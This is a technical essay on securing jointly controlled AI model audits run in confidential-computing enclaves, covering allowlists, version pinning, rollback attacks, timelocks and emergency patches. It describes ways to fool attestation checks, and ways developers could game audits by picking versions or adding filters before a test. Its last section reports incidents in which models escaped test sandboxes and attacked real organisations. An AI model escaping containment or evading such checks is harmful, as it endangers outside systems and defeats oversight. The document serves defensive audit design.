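Publishing signers' names can also make capture easier, since a briber then knows whom to approach. Version 1.8 of Debian's constitution required an official to list all the votes cast. The current version still lets anyone verify the outcome, but it keeps secret which developer cast which vote. An audit could publish the institution and role behind each signature, and give the signers' names only to an oversight body that can question them.

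## Keeping the allowlist of approved images

A public record of approvals helps investigators after an incident. To stop an unapproved version from running, each side needs a verifier, a program that checks an enclave against the allowlist before releasing that side's decryption key.

### What an entry holds

The comparison needs only the measurement, but nobody could tell from it alone which source code it came from or when the approval ends. The table shows a fuller entry for version 8 of an imaginary harness.

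| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Hashes of the whole image, the kernel and the application | Identifies the software that may receive keys |
| Source commit | Identifier of one exact state of the source code | Shows what the reviewers read |
| Build recipe | Compiler version, lock file and build commands | Lets both sides rebuild the image |
| Change class | Harness | Determines who has to sign |
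| Signatures | Two from the developer, two from the regulator | Prove that both sides approved |
| Earliest start | 15 March | Leaves time for objections |
| Expiry | 15 June | Ends the approval unless the signers renew it |
| Minimum firmware level | One value per processor model | Keeps keys away from machines with known flaws |
| Status | Approved | Shows people where the version stands |

The measurement field often has to hold several values. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels that an attestation can cover: the chip, its firmware, the operating system's kernel, and all other software. Cloud providers don't always expose evidence for all four. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* documentation, a Nitro Enclave reports one hash for the whole image file, one for the kernel, and one for the application. An enclave started in debug mode reports only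 zeros, so no allowlist entry should contain an all-zero value.

The measurement may not cover files that an enclave loads after launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this gap in a Meta service that summarises WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. The enclave read a settings file after the chip had computed the measurement. An insider could have used one of those settings to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain. In an audit, the allowlist entry should include the hash of any settings file, or the approved image should reject settings outside a narrow range.

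Firmware needs its own field because a correct image is unsafe on a chip whose firmware has a known flaw. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp system compared the firmware level stated in the attestation report with the required minimum. An attacker who controls old firmware can make it report a newer level, so the verifier should read the level from AMD's signed certificate instead. Even this may not be enough, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on one generation of AMD server processors that lets attackers forge reports for any firmware level. A cautious list would leave that generation out.

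Microsoft's CCF stores a minimum firmware level for each processor model, and members can change it through a governance action. Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* explains that a new service takes this value from its first machine. If that machine's firmware is out of date, the minimum starts too low, so audit parties should set it themselves. But a strict minimum can leave them without a platform that meets it. The cloud platform used in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* reported its firmware as out of date, and the experiment went ahead only because its policy explicitly accepted that.

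An allowlist entry's expiry date should depend on how often that component changes. In the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), approvals last for weeks for the enclave's base image, which Meta updates weekly, and for months for AI models. Entries for audit harnesses should not expire very quickly, because signers who renew an entry every two weeks may stop thinking about what they are approving. An audit should start only if the harness's entry will still be valid when the audit ends.

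The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a common file format for reference measurements. An early IETF draft requires each entry to have an end date but not a start date, and IETF's *CoRIM* (2022) adds a separate list of entries withdrawn before they expire. The format was still a draft in March 2026, when *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reached revision 10. Audit parties could use the format for hashes, firmware levels and signatures, but would probably have to add the change class themselves.

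### A sample list

A proposed version has an entry in the allowlist but lacks some signatures. An approved version has all its signatures and is waiting for its start date, when it becomes active and may start new audits. A retired version may only finish audits that began with it, and a revoked version gets no keys at all. The table tracks three versions of the harness.

| Date | Version 7 | Version 8 | Version 9 |
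|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Active | Proposed | |
| 8 March | Active | Approved | |
| 15 March | Retired | Active | |
| 2 April | Retired | Active | Proposed |
| 9 April | Retired | Active | Approved |
| 12 April | Retired | Revoked | Approved |
| 16 April | Retired | Revoked | Active |

People have to act only to propose, sign or revoke a version. The verifier should work out all other status changes from the dates and signatures instead of relying on the list's status field. Otherwise, anyone able to edit that field could make a proposed version active. In the sample, no version is active from 12 to 16 April, so no audit can start then.

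When an enclave requests a key, the verifier fetches the newest allowlist and checks both sides' signatures on it. After the usual attestation checks, it compares the firmware level with the minimum and looks up the reported measurement. It then checks the entry's signatures, dates and status, and which audit the request is for. The table below applies these rules to the sample list.

| Request | Result | Reason |
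|---|---|---|
| 10 March, version 8, new audit | No key | Version 8 may not start before 15 March |
| 17 March, version 8, new audit | Key released | Version 8 is active |
| 20 March, version 7, new audit | No key | Version 7 has retired |
| 20 March, version 7, audit begun on 3 March | Key released | The audit began with version 7 |
| 13 April, version 8, audit begun on 17 March | No key | Version 8 is revoked |

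Existing key services already compare an enclave's image with an approved one. AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves* describes a rule that lets Amazon's key service decrypt only if the attested image hash matches the one in the key's policy. The key's owner alone writes that policy, so each side would still have to keep its policy consistent with the joint list. Dstack-style key services, such as the one in Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*, check a public record instead.

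All these checks happen when the verifier releases a key. An enclave that already holds the weights keeps them until it shuts down, even if the parties revoke its version in the meantime. Starting a fresh enclave for each run limits the damage to one run.

### Approving a signing key instead of each image

Adding a separate allowlist entry for every release requires a lot of signing. AWS offers an alternative in which the builder signs the image file with a private key and the attestation includes a hash of the matching certificate. A key-release rule can require that certificate instead of a particular image hash, so the rule keeps working when the image changes. AWS recommends also requiring a hash of the role assigned to the server that launches the enclave, "for the best flexibility".

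This makes sense for a company that builds and runs its own software and wants to keep outsiders away from its keys, but in an audit it removes joint control. If the regulator holds the signing key, it can sign a harness that copies out the weights, and the developer's verifier will release the weights to it. If the developer holds the key, it can sign a harness that copies out the questions, and the regulator's verifier will release them. Checking the server's role doesn't help, because the role shows where the enclave is running but not what it does, and the party that rents the server chooses the role.

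The two sides could split the private key so that neither can sign alone. This restores joint approval, but the verifier still can't tell version 8 from version 5, because both have the same certificate. To withdraw one faulty version, the parties would have to replace the certificate and re-sign every version they want to keep. Amazon's launch command won't launch an image whose certificate has expired, but the expiry date applies to every image signed with that certificate.

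Approving a key suits question files better, because the regulator may change them alone within agreed limits.

Approving each hash is workable in practice. Lit Protocol, whose hosted service runs in enclaves, requires two of four key holders to approve each new hash. Before signing, they should recompute the hash, trace it to a reviewed commit and read the changes since the last listed release. If someone deploys an image without this approval, the enclave starts but gets no keys. Lit controls the group of signers, so this is not joint control by two institutions. A separate group controlled by Phala approves the operating system images, so anyone who relies on the service has to trust both lists.

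### When old and new versions overlap

Services that have to stay online usually accept both the old and new versions during an update. Otherwise, the verifier would reject every machine that hadn't yet received the new one. *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group for enclave technology, recommends this overlap. The operator adds the new measurement to the verifier's rules before the rollout and leaves the old one in place. If the rollout succeeds, the operator removes the old measurement. If it fails, the operator removes the new one and goes back to the old software.

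CCF's upgrade procedure follows the same order. In Microsoft's example, a service runs on three enclaves. The members register the new measurement and vote to trust three new enclaves, bringing the total to six. They then retire the old enclaves one at a time before removing the old measurement from the trusted list.

Overlap can cause trouble even if everyone is honest. Microsoft warns of a bug in two CCF releases that could crash the new enclaves if an old one became leader again during the upgrade. An affected service might have needed full disaster recovery.

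The Consortium designed its pattern to avoid downtime, and the pattern does not address a problem that arises in audits. While both versions are valid, whoever launches the enclave can choose between them. Suppose version 7 cuts off answers after 256 tokens and version 8 lets the model finish. A developer that wants to hide dangerous answers will launch version 7, and the regulator's verifier will accept it. The regulator could also pick whichever version makes the developer look worse.

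A developer can also gain from choosing between two versions when neither is easier. If each version uses 500 different questions of equal difficulty and the model gets about half of them right, the higher score is on average about 1.3 percentage points too high. A developer could run both versions and publish only that score. The regulator's verifier releases the question key for each run, so its log would record both runs, but someone would have to compare the log with the published results to notice the missing one.

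### Fixing one version for each audit

An audit doesn't need to stay online the way a messaging service does, so the parties can avoid the overlap. Before the first run, both sides sign an audit record containing the model's hash, the harness version, and the start and end dates. Both verifiers then release keys for that audit only to that harness version. Different audits can still run different versions at the same time.

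The parties also need a rule for choosing the version, or the developer could time the start to get the one it prefers. In the sample list, a developer that prefers version 7 would try to start on 14 March, and one that prefers version 8 would try to wait until the next day. To prevent this, the regulator could announce the start date before anyone proposes the next version. Alternatively, the parties could always use the newest version active on a date fixed in the audit agreement, even if the developer isn't ready until later.

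Keeping the version fixed becomes a problem if that version turns out to be faulty. The ten Inspect versions that changed marks between July and October average about 2.3 every four weeks. If one in ten of them affected a scorer the audit uses, a four-week audit would have about a 20% chance of encountering at least one such change.

Starting again is rarely practical. Suppose the parties find a scoring fault at the end of day 10 of a 20-day audit. Reviewing the repair takes two working days if both sides begin at once. The sample list then imposes a one-week wait before the new version may start, which uses another five working days. That leaves three days to repeat ten days of testing, so the parties would have to either extend the audit or accept a smaller test.

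The parties can instead finish the audit with the faulty version and mark the stored answers again with the repaired one. This takes less compute because it doesn't need the model, and any difference in the score comes from the repair alone. They should mark every answer again, because switching versions halfway would apply different rules to the two halves of the audit. They should also agree on this procedure before the audit, so that nobody can decide whether a fault matters after seeing which way it moves the score.

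Marking the answers again doesn't help if the fault affected what the model saw. A model might answer differently after a change like Inspect's reordering of text and images in some prompts, so those questions have to go to the model again. A fault that leaks weights or questions is more urgent, so the parties have to revoke the version and stop the audit.

### Old lists presented as current

The signatures on an old allowlist stay valid, so someone who controls the connection to a verifier can send it that list instead of the current one. In the sample, the parties revoked version 8 on 12 April. If they revoked it because it leaked questions, a dishonest developer would gain by showing the regulator's verifier the list from 11 April, in which version 8 is still active.

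The Update Framework has names for several attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a computer to accept software older than a version it has already found to be available. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same outdated list, so the computer never detects that a newer one exists.

Meta's WhatsApp service had this weakness. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), a review by the security company NCC Group, found that the app accepted any enclave image for which Cloudflare, an outside company, had signed the hash. The signed record included a date, but the app never checked it. An attacker could therefore have kept running an old image with a known flaw, realistically until Meta updated the app, and an update could take up to three months to reach all phones. By April 2025 Meta had added a check that rejects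 records more than 90 days old.

**Counters.** Each list can have a number, and the verifier can refuse any list with a lower number than the highest it has received. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a similar defence for small connected devices, where a protected record holds the latest version of each program. A counter stops rollback but not a freeze, because a verifier that has never received list 31 will still accept list 30. Someone who obtains enough signing keys could also publish a list with an enormous number, and the verifier would then reject every legitimate list as old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack.

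An expiry date on the list limits how long a freeze can last. Bakos Lang and colleagues mention that an expiry of about a week is common for similar checks on website certificates. Meta now publishes its list of revoked items every three hours, and each signature on it expires after 24 hours, so an attacker who blocks updates can hide a revocation for at most a day. Audit staff can't sign a new list every few hours, but an automatic service can sign a short statement that list 31 is still the latest, as The Update Framework's timestamp role does. Someone who steals only that service's key can prolong a freeze but can't add a version. However, if the signing service were down for more than a day, every audit would stop.

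Expiry also depends on a correct clock. The verifiers in an audit can use their owners' clocks, but a key service inside an enclave may get the time from a host that the attacker controls. Meta first had the enclave use the later of its own time and the time sent by the user's phone. The enclave now uses a processor counter that the host can't influence, which it sets from an authenticated time server when it starts.

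**Public logs.** If the parties publish every list in a log that neither controls, anyone can check whether one side received a different list from the other, but the log exposes this kind of fraud only if somebody checks. Conventional logs store hashes in a tree structure, which lets a user verify that an entry is included. Meta uses a simpler log kept by Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues criticised documents whose wording suggested that it was a tree-based log, and Meta's white paper now states that it isn't.

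Old versions can also come back without forgery. Lit Protocol leaves old hashes on its list, so its staff can return to an earlier version without a new approval. This helps when an update breaks the service. In an audit, this practice would let one side bring back an outdated test, so the retired status should take effect automatically.

### Passing stored data to a new version

A new version of the harness needs to read data that an old version saved, for example to mark stored answers again or to keep a running total of how much output an audit has released. Enclaves usually encrypt saved data with a key that only the same software can obtain, so an updated harness cannot decrypt what the old version saved.

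Castes and Bugnion (2022), in *Attestable Software Versioning for Stateful Confidential Computing*, point out that a measurement gives a user enough information only if the enclave keeps no lasting data, because it identifies the program but not the origin of the data the program holds. Suppose a tampered harness replaces dangerous answers with refusals and then passes the file to version 9. Version 9 will grade the false answers accurately, and its attestation will show an approved measurement.

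Castes and Bugnion propose including an enclave's history in its measurement. The history is an ordered list of the versions that have held the data, and the operator adds it to the end of the enclave's memory before launch. The chip's measurement then covers both the program and the history, so it no longer matches the program's hash on the allowlist. The operator therefore saves the intermediate state of the hash calculation after processing the program but before processing the history. A user can finish the calculation from that state to get the hash of the program alone and look it up on the allowlist. The user can also add the history before finishing and check that the result matches the measurement that the chip signed.

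An old enclave A hands its data to a new enclave B only if two conditions hold:

- every version in A's history also appears in B's history, in the same order;
- every version in B's history appears on the allowlist, in the same order.

In the paper's example, the allowlist contains versions 1, 3, 4 and 5. Version 4 has the history 1, 3, 4 and can pass its data to version 5, whose history is 1, 3, 4, 5. Version 5 can't pass data back, because version 4's history doesn't include version 5. A build with the history 1, 2, 4, 5 gets no data, because version 2 was never on the list.

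In this design, the operator adds versions to the list, and users either approve them or rely on the public record to hold the operator to account. An audit would use the jointly signed allowlist instead. The paper's list is also permanent, but audit parties will sometimes revoke a version. If they delete version 3 from the list, any data that passed through it can no longer be used. That is right if version 3 could have altered the answers, but wasteful if they revoked it for an unrelated flaw. They should therefore keep revoked versions on the list and record whether data from each one is still acceptable. The proposal is a three-page workshop paper and its prototype is unfinished, so an audit team would have to build much of this itself.

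Audit parties could also avoid the handover. Castes and Bugnion mention that when the messaging service Signal updates one of its services, users move their own keys to the new enclave. In an audit, each side could hold half of the key that encrypts the stored answers and send its half to the new enclave after the usual checks. The old enclave would sign the file together with an attestation, so that the new enclave could verify which version wrote it.

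Neither arrangement prevents someone from giving the new version an old copy of the data. For stored answers, the parties can compare the file's hash with one they recorded at the end of the run. An old copy of a running total of released output sets the count back and lets more data leave. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* suggests storing a protected counter value with the data, so that an outdated copy no longer matches the counter. Its design also limits how many copies of an enclave may run at once, because two copies with separate totals could together release twice the limit.

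## Setting a waiting period before a new version runs

In the sample allowlist, version 8 could not run until a week after its last signature. The reviewers have finished by then, so the delay guards against failures in the approval itself. A verifier accepts a signature made with a stolen key or by a coerced employee, because both are valid. If a version could run as soon as the last signature arrived, a thief with enough keys might have the weights within the hour. With an activation delay, the bad version is on the list for some days before it can run, so somebody has time to stop it. People outside the review can also use those days to rebuild the image, run it on a public model and object.

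### Who has to watch

A delay achieves nothing if nobody looks at the list, and different failures need different watchers.

If a key is stolen, only its owner can tell that a signature isn't theirs. Every signature should therefore trigger a message to all the key holders through a channel the thief is unlikely to control as well, which rules out an email to the laptop that held the key. Under a two-of-three rule, the third key holder can also phone the other two and ask whether they signed.

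A coerced signer knows about the problem from the start but may not be free to report it. A waiting period helps only if it outlasts the threat and the signer has someone to tell. If the signer's own director is applying the pressure, the signer must be able to reach someone outside the director's control.

Anyone can rebuild the image if the harness is public, but a developer's code for running its model may be secret, as Gemini's was. In that case, only the two institutions and any third party with access can act as watchers. At least one of them should have a named person on duty, because otherwise the signers and watchers may each assume the other is checking.

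### How dstack does it

Dstack's key service releases keys only to versions approved on a public blockchain. The approved measurements sit in a contract there, a program that anyone can read. *Dstack* presents this as a way to tie every deployment and upgrade to a public decision. The company Phala runs a cloud service on dstack, and Phala's *Governance Operations* sets out the procedure for changing the list:

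1. **Propose.** A signer submits the change, for example a new measurement.
2. **Collect signatures.** For production, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, with at least two-thirds of them signing, such as four of six.
3. **Wait.** The change goes into a timelock, a contract that will not carry it out until the delay has passed. The typical delay is 1 to 4 hours on a test network and 24 to 72 hours in production.
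4. **Execute.** Someone with permission triggers the change, and the key service applies it at its next query.

A change that shortens the delay must also wait out the current delay. A thief who wants to cut it from 72 hours to one must first wait 72 hours, while the request is publicly visible.

These protections are optional, though. Phala describes both the signing group and the timelock as "not part of dstack". In the simplest set-up, a single administrator edits the list and the change takes effect immediately. An audit partner who knows that a service uses dstack still has to look up who owns the contract and how long its delay is.

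Watchers also see very little. In Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts*, the functions for adding and removing images take only a 32-byte hash, with nothing to connect it to the source code. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of dstack, calls reproducible builds ideal but often impractical. It describes compiling the program inside a dstack enclave instead, so that attestation covers both fetching the code and building it. Watchers can then check the attestation without rebuilding the program, but they have to trust the enclave that built it.

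The hardest part is stopping a change. Phala advises signers who disagree to withhold their signatures and talk to the others, and warns that nobody can cancel a change after execution. The timelock contract comes from OpenZeppelin, a widely used code library, and by default only whoever schedules a change can cancel it. In the recommended set-up, that is the signing group as a whole, so if one of six signers discovers a theft, three others must agree before the group can cancel the change. If the thief holds four keys, the two honest signers can't cancel it.

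An audit should make cancelling a new version easier than approving it. Any key holder on either side should be able to cancel a version during its waiting period, because at worst the parties have to sign it again.

Phala notes that most upgrades need approval because the enclave's measurement covers the code, so a minor fix waits as long as a new operating system. The old version keeps running in the meantime. Phala says that when an operator prepares an update on its cloud, the token for completing it lasts 14 days. Both the signing and the waiting period have to fit into that time, so a three-day wait leaves 11 days to collect signatures, and a seven-day wait leaves seven.

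### Should removals wait too?

The delay in dstack's recommended set-up also applies to revocations. Phala says that nobody can skip it, even in an emergency, because skipping it would allow covert changes. Phala tells operators to plan for the delay.

Delaying a revocation could be disastrous in an audit. Suppose the signers discover that version 8 writes a 10-megabyte debugging log on each run. Copying out the 4-gigabyte model from the Cambridge prototype through that log would take 400 runs. At ten minutes a run, 432 runs fit into a 72-hour wait, so a thief could take the whole model before the revocation takes effect. Attackers could also see from the queued revocation which version to examine.

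There is a case for delaying removals as well, because a removal can be an attack and a delay would give the other parties time to object. Someone with stolen keys could revoke the only approved version of a messaging service and cut off all its users. A developer expecting a bad result could revoke the harness just before the test, if its own signatures were enough to do so. Removing a new version can also push people back to an older one with known faults.

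The waiting period should apply to additions to the approved list and not to removals, because the parties can restart an interrupted audit but can't recall leaked weights. Either side can also stop an audit at once by withholding its decryption key, so a delay on removals binds only a party that has handed its key to a service that follows the list. A developer would be unwise to hand over its key without keeping the right to withdraw it immediately.

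Malicious removals are easier to handle if removals are temporary. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested something similar for rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum's main chain and report the results back to it. Many rollups have a security council, a group that can change the software if enough members sign. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) considers the objection that six of eight council members may not sign quickly enough when someone finds a critical bug. He suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks to give the others time to act.

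Either side of an audit could likewise suspend a version alone, with the suspension ending after five working days unless both sides confirm it. Days under suspension should not count toward the audit's time limit. Otherwise, a developer facing 20 working days of testing could avoid five of them with each suspension. Lifting a suspension needs no new waiting period, since both sides have already approved the version. Getting a repaired version into use quickly needs a separate emergency path.

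### Intel's twelve-month wait

Intel delays a kind of removal, and for much longer than dstack does. When the company fixes a flaw in the firmware or other software beneath its enclaves, it publishes signed data that verifiers use to judge whether a machine is up to date. Once a verifier uses the new data, machines without the fix count as outdated. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives two dates for each round of fixes:

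| Round | "Early" data | "Standard" data |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

The verifier chooses between them, and the default is "standard". From August 2026 to February 2027, a verifier left on the default would still accept TDX machines that lack the February 2026 fixes. According to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, verifiers can also request a numbered round between the two.

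A grace period gives operators time to update their machines. Intel says that enforcing a new level at once could deny service to a large percentage of users whose machines have not been updated. Waiting also leaves time to find mistakes in the new data. In mid-May 2025, Intel published "early" data for round 19 that wrongly required a BIOS update from some machines when a lighter update should have sufficed. Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, attributed this to an implementation oversight and announced a correction. The error did not affect verifiers on the default setting.

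Twelve months is still very long. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that the old and new data used to overlap by at most six weeks, but the overlap grew to six months for the March 2024 round and twelve months for the November 2024 round. Until Intel added the round numbers in 2025, a verifier relying on Intel's signature alone couldn't tell old data from new, so a cloud company could put off security updates for a year without its customers knowing. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, sells products in this field, but the dates support the complaint. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined two systems that used Intel's older enclaves, the blockchain Secret Network and the video player PowerDVD, and found that neither vendor could keep up with the security updates. This helps explain why vendors want a grace period and why their users should worry about it.

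Intel's own attestation service, Trust Authority, applies each new level as soon as Intel publishes it. Two verifiers that both rely on Intel can therefore disagree about the same machine.

An audit runs on a few rented servers, so enforcing a new level quickly would cut off hardly any users. The parties can use the "early" data and agree on a short grace period, perhaps two weeks, for the cloud company to install the fix.

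Intel withdraws individual keys much faster. After researchers behind the TEE.fail attack built a bot that faked attestations with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to fetch new copies dated after 9 November 2025. But verifiers usually work from stored copies, which expire 30 days after download under Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*. A verifier that had fetched its list the day before could have kept accepting the forgeries until early December.

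### Longer delays on blockchains

Some blockchain systems make upgrades wait longer than dstack's three days. L2BEAT, a site that rates rollups, looks at the exit window, the time users have to withdraw their money before an unwanted upgrade takes effect. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) requires at least 7 days for the middle rating, unless the security council makes the upgrade. The top rating requires 30 days, with an exception for bugs that the system detects on the chain.

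Arbitrum, one of these rollups, had a 12-member council that could change its software in two ways. According to a proposal on the voting site Tally, nine members could sign to make a change immediately, while seven could make one only after waits of 3, 7 and 3 days, so 13 days of waiting in effect replaced two signatures. Arbitrum's members then considered another Tally proposal to lengthen the first wait from 3 to 8 days.

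L2BEAT supported the change in the forum thread *Constitutional* because it would give the council more time to act against a malicious proposal and users more time to leave. The *Arbitrum L2 Time Lock Delay Proposal Security Review* agreed that complex upgrades needed longer review, but noted that each would take five more days. One voter in *Constitutional* worried about urgent fixes but voted in favour because the council could still act immediately.

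The full delay later stood at 18 days. A proposal on the governance site Goverland would let council members replace their own keys, but each replacement would take effect only after the 18 days. Even if a member suspected a theft, the old key would keep working during that time. In an audit, a key holder should be able to cancel a suspect key immediately, and only the new key should be subject to the delay.

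Much of the case for a 7- or 30-day waiting period does not apply to an audit. Rollups use long waits because they already hold users' money, which takes time to withdraw. A developer who dislikes a new harness can withhold the weights, so the audit parties need only enough time to notice a problem.

### Choosing the length

Suppose an independent check of a new version takes two days on average, and that durations are exponential, so an unfinished check is as likely to finish in the next day as it was on the first. The share of checks that finish within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/2). The table also shows the results for three checkers who work separately.

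| Wait | A single checker has finished | At least one of three has finished | All three have finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | 78% | 6% |
| 3 days | 78% | 99% | 47% |
| 5 days | 92% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 7 days | 97% | over 99.9% | 91% |

A three-day waiting period is plenty when three reviewers all rebuild the image and compare hashes, because only one of them has to finish. If one reviewer rebuilds the image, another tests the scoring and a third looks for leaks, all three have to finish, and three days is too short more than half the time.

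The exponential assumption probably overstates the chance of finishing a check during a short wait, because nobody finishes a rebuild in ten minutes. The days in the calculation should also be working days, but a timelock counts seconds. A thief would start the wait on a Friday evening, because the 72 hours after 6 p.m. contain only one working day, and a lone checker would finish in time in only 39% of cases.

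Each extra day of waiting helps less than the one before. Going from three days to four lets another 9% of checks finish, and going from seven to eight only 1%, but each extra day delays every ordinary fix by a full day. How long to wait depends on how much harm a bad version could do. Suppose one version in 50 has a fault that a finished check would catch, and that letting it run does as much harm as *H* days of waiting. The expected harm per version, measured in days of waiting, is *t* + (*H*/50) × e^(−*t*/2), which is lowest at *t* = 2 ln(*H*/100).

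The best delay is zero if the fault does as much harm as 100 days of waiting, and each tenfold increase in harm adds 4.6 days, so it is 4.6 days at 1,000 and 9.2 days at 10,000. Nobody knows the true value of *H*, and one in 50 is also invented, but being wrong by a factor of two in either changes the answer by only 1.4 days. A new harness or base image that can leak the weights should probably wait about a week. A day or two is enough when the risk is a scoring fault, which the parties can repair by rescoring the stored answers.

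A waiting period doesn't lengthen the backlog, because it takes no reviewer time and several versions can wait at once. With batches every four weeks, a one-week wait means a fix would take five to nine weeks to come into use instead of four to eight. If a checker finds a fault, the corrected version has to start the wait again, which will tempt people to let small faults through near the end of the week. The parties can reduce this temptation by agreeing to fix small faults in the next batch and note them on the list until then.

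### Warning the developer

Blockchains use a waiting period to make a change public before it takes effect, but in an audit the notice also reaches the developer whose model will be tested. A developer that learned on Monday that a new test on cyberattacks would start the following Monday could train the model to refuse such requests or put a filter in front of it. Shortening the wait helps little, because adding a filter may take only a day.

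The harness is a smaller problem because the developer has to co-sign it and so has read it before the wait begins. A new harness can still reveal the subject of the next test, for instance by adding a tool that controls laboratory software. The regulator could add such tools well in advance, along with some that it has no immediate plan to use, but reviewers would then have to read code that the next audit doesn't need.

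The questions and grading instructions matter more because the developer doesn't normally see them. The regulator has a few ways to limit what a notice reveals.

If the regulator publishes only a hash of each new version, the developer still learns when the content changes. When questions are replaced only before audits, the developer can infer from the timing that one is coming. The regulator could prevent this by publishing a new hash every month, with a new random value in the file so that the hash changes even when the questions don't. But outsiders can't review the content from a hash, so the waiting period only helps the regulator's own key holders, who might notice a version they never signed.

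The regulator can publish the harness and the scoring code but encrypt the questions, giving the key to an independent reader who checks them during the waiting period. This keeps some outside scrutiny, but it depends on one or two people. If the reader misses a badly worded chemistry question that the developer's specialists might have caught, the specialists won't see it until the regulator retires it.

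The regulator can publish the whole test and announce a 90-day window in which it will run, without giving the date. This improves scrutiny because everybody can read the test and has longer to do so. But the developer gets 45 days on average to prepare, and if preparing takes 30 days, two-thirds of the possible dates come too late to catch the developer unprepared. A window works only against measures that a developer can't keep up for long, such as putting a specially cautious model in place for the day of the test. The developer also needs some hours' notice to send the weights, and the harness could be about 32 Inspect releases old by the end of the window.

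| Notice | What the developer learns | Who can check the test before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full text and date | Everything | Everyone |
| Hash only | That something has changed | The regulator's own staff |
| Sealed content | The harness, the scoring code and the date | The regulator and an independent reader |
| Full text and a window | Everything except the day | Everyone, for longer |

Sealing is the best of these for secret questions, and a window suits tests whose content is already public. Both work better if the developer has to commit to its model first. Before the regulator announces anything, the developer would give it hashes of the weights and of any filters and standing instructions the model runs with. If the developer changes any of these after the notice, the hash in the audit's attestation will no longer match, and the regulator can ask why. This commitment does not reduce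 scrutiny, because it hides no part of the test.

Committing to a model's hash protects only the current audit. The developer can train its next model on whatever subject the notice revealed, so the questions have to stay sealed even after the hash is fixed. If the developer releases a new model during the wait, the regulator has to choose between auditing the model it has a hash for and the one people are using.

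## Handling emergency patches

Some faults can't wait the five to nine weeks it takes to go through the next batch of updates, a full review and a week on the allowlist. An emergency patch is a change that the parties put into use faster by postponing checks. This gives a side that wants to run a change the other side hasn't read a reason to call it urgent, so the audit agreement should define in advance what counts as an emergency.

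### What counts as an emergency

Four kinds of fault should qualify:

- a flaw that could leak the weights or the test content;
- a hardware guarantee that no longer holds;
- a test that can reach real systems outside the audit;
- a scoring error, found mid-audit, that the parties can't repair by marking the stored answers again.

"Security fix" would be too loose a criterion for an emergency. Inspect had about 11 security fixes between 12 and 31 October, roughly one every two days, and an emergency procedure used that often would replace the ordinary one. Whoever declares an emergency should have to name the asset at risk and explain how the fault reaches it in this audit. A launch date never qualifies. The Inspect flaw that let model-written text run as code qualifies only if the audit uses the scorer for mathematical answers.

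The fault may lie outside the harness, for example in a protocol that clients use to check an enclave and open an encrypted connection to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on one such protocol, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can divert the connection so that the client checks a genuine enclave but then encrypts its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer that sends weights over such a connection should stop until it knows whether its own set-up is exposed.

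Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March. In May, it saw attackers probe its public systems and try unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. If they had copied secret test questions, an audit using those questions would have faced an emergency even though its code was not faulty.

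### Who may do what

Either side alone can approve a step that only reduces what can run, but both must approve any step that lets something new run. The time limits in the table are suggestions for an audit of about 20 working days.

| Step | Who may act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the runs | Either side alone | At once |
| Revoke the version | Either side alone for five working days, then both | Within the hour |
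| Write a narrow patch | Either side; the other reads every changed line | One to three days |
| Sign it | One key holder from each side, neither of them its author | Then 24 hours before the first run |
| Let it expire | Automatic | Ten working days after the first run |
| Ratify it | Both sides, with the full review and the ordinary quorum | Before it expires |
| Review what happened | Both sides and the third party | Four weeks |
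| Rerun audits | The regulator chooses which; the developer supplies the weights | As agreed |

If one side can't be reached, the audit stays stopped. The only correction the regulator can make alone is to withdraw a question or task, because removing a task adds nothing that could leak the weights.

### Stopping

Stopping the audit code does far less harm than a leak. If a leaking version does as much harm as 1,000 days of waiting, a three-day stop is worthwhile whenever the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 0.3%. Stopping should not require proof, because such a rule would do more harm than the false alarms it prevented.

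Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives a better idea of the benefits and drawbacks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity test records and stopped all cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs by the next day. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation partner had left internet access open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines, and another reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

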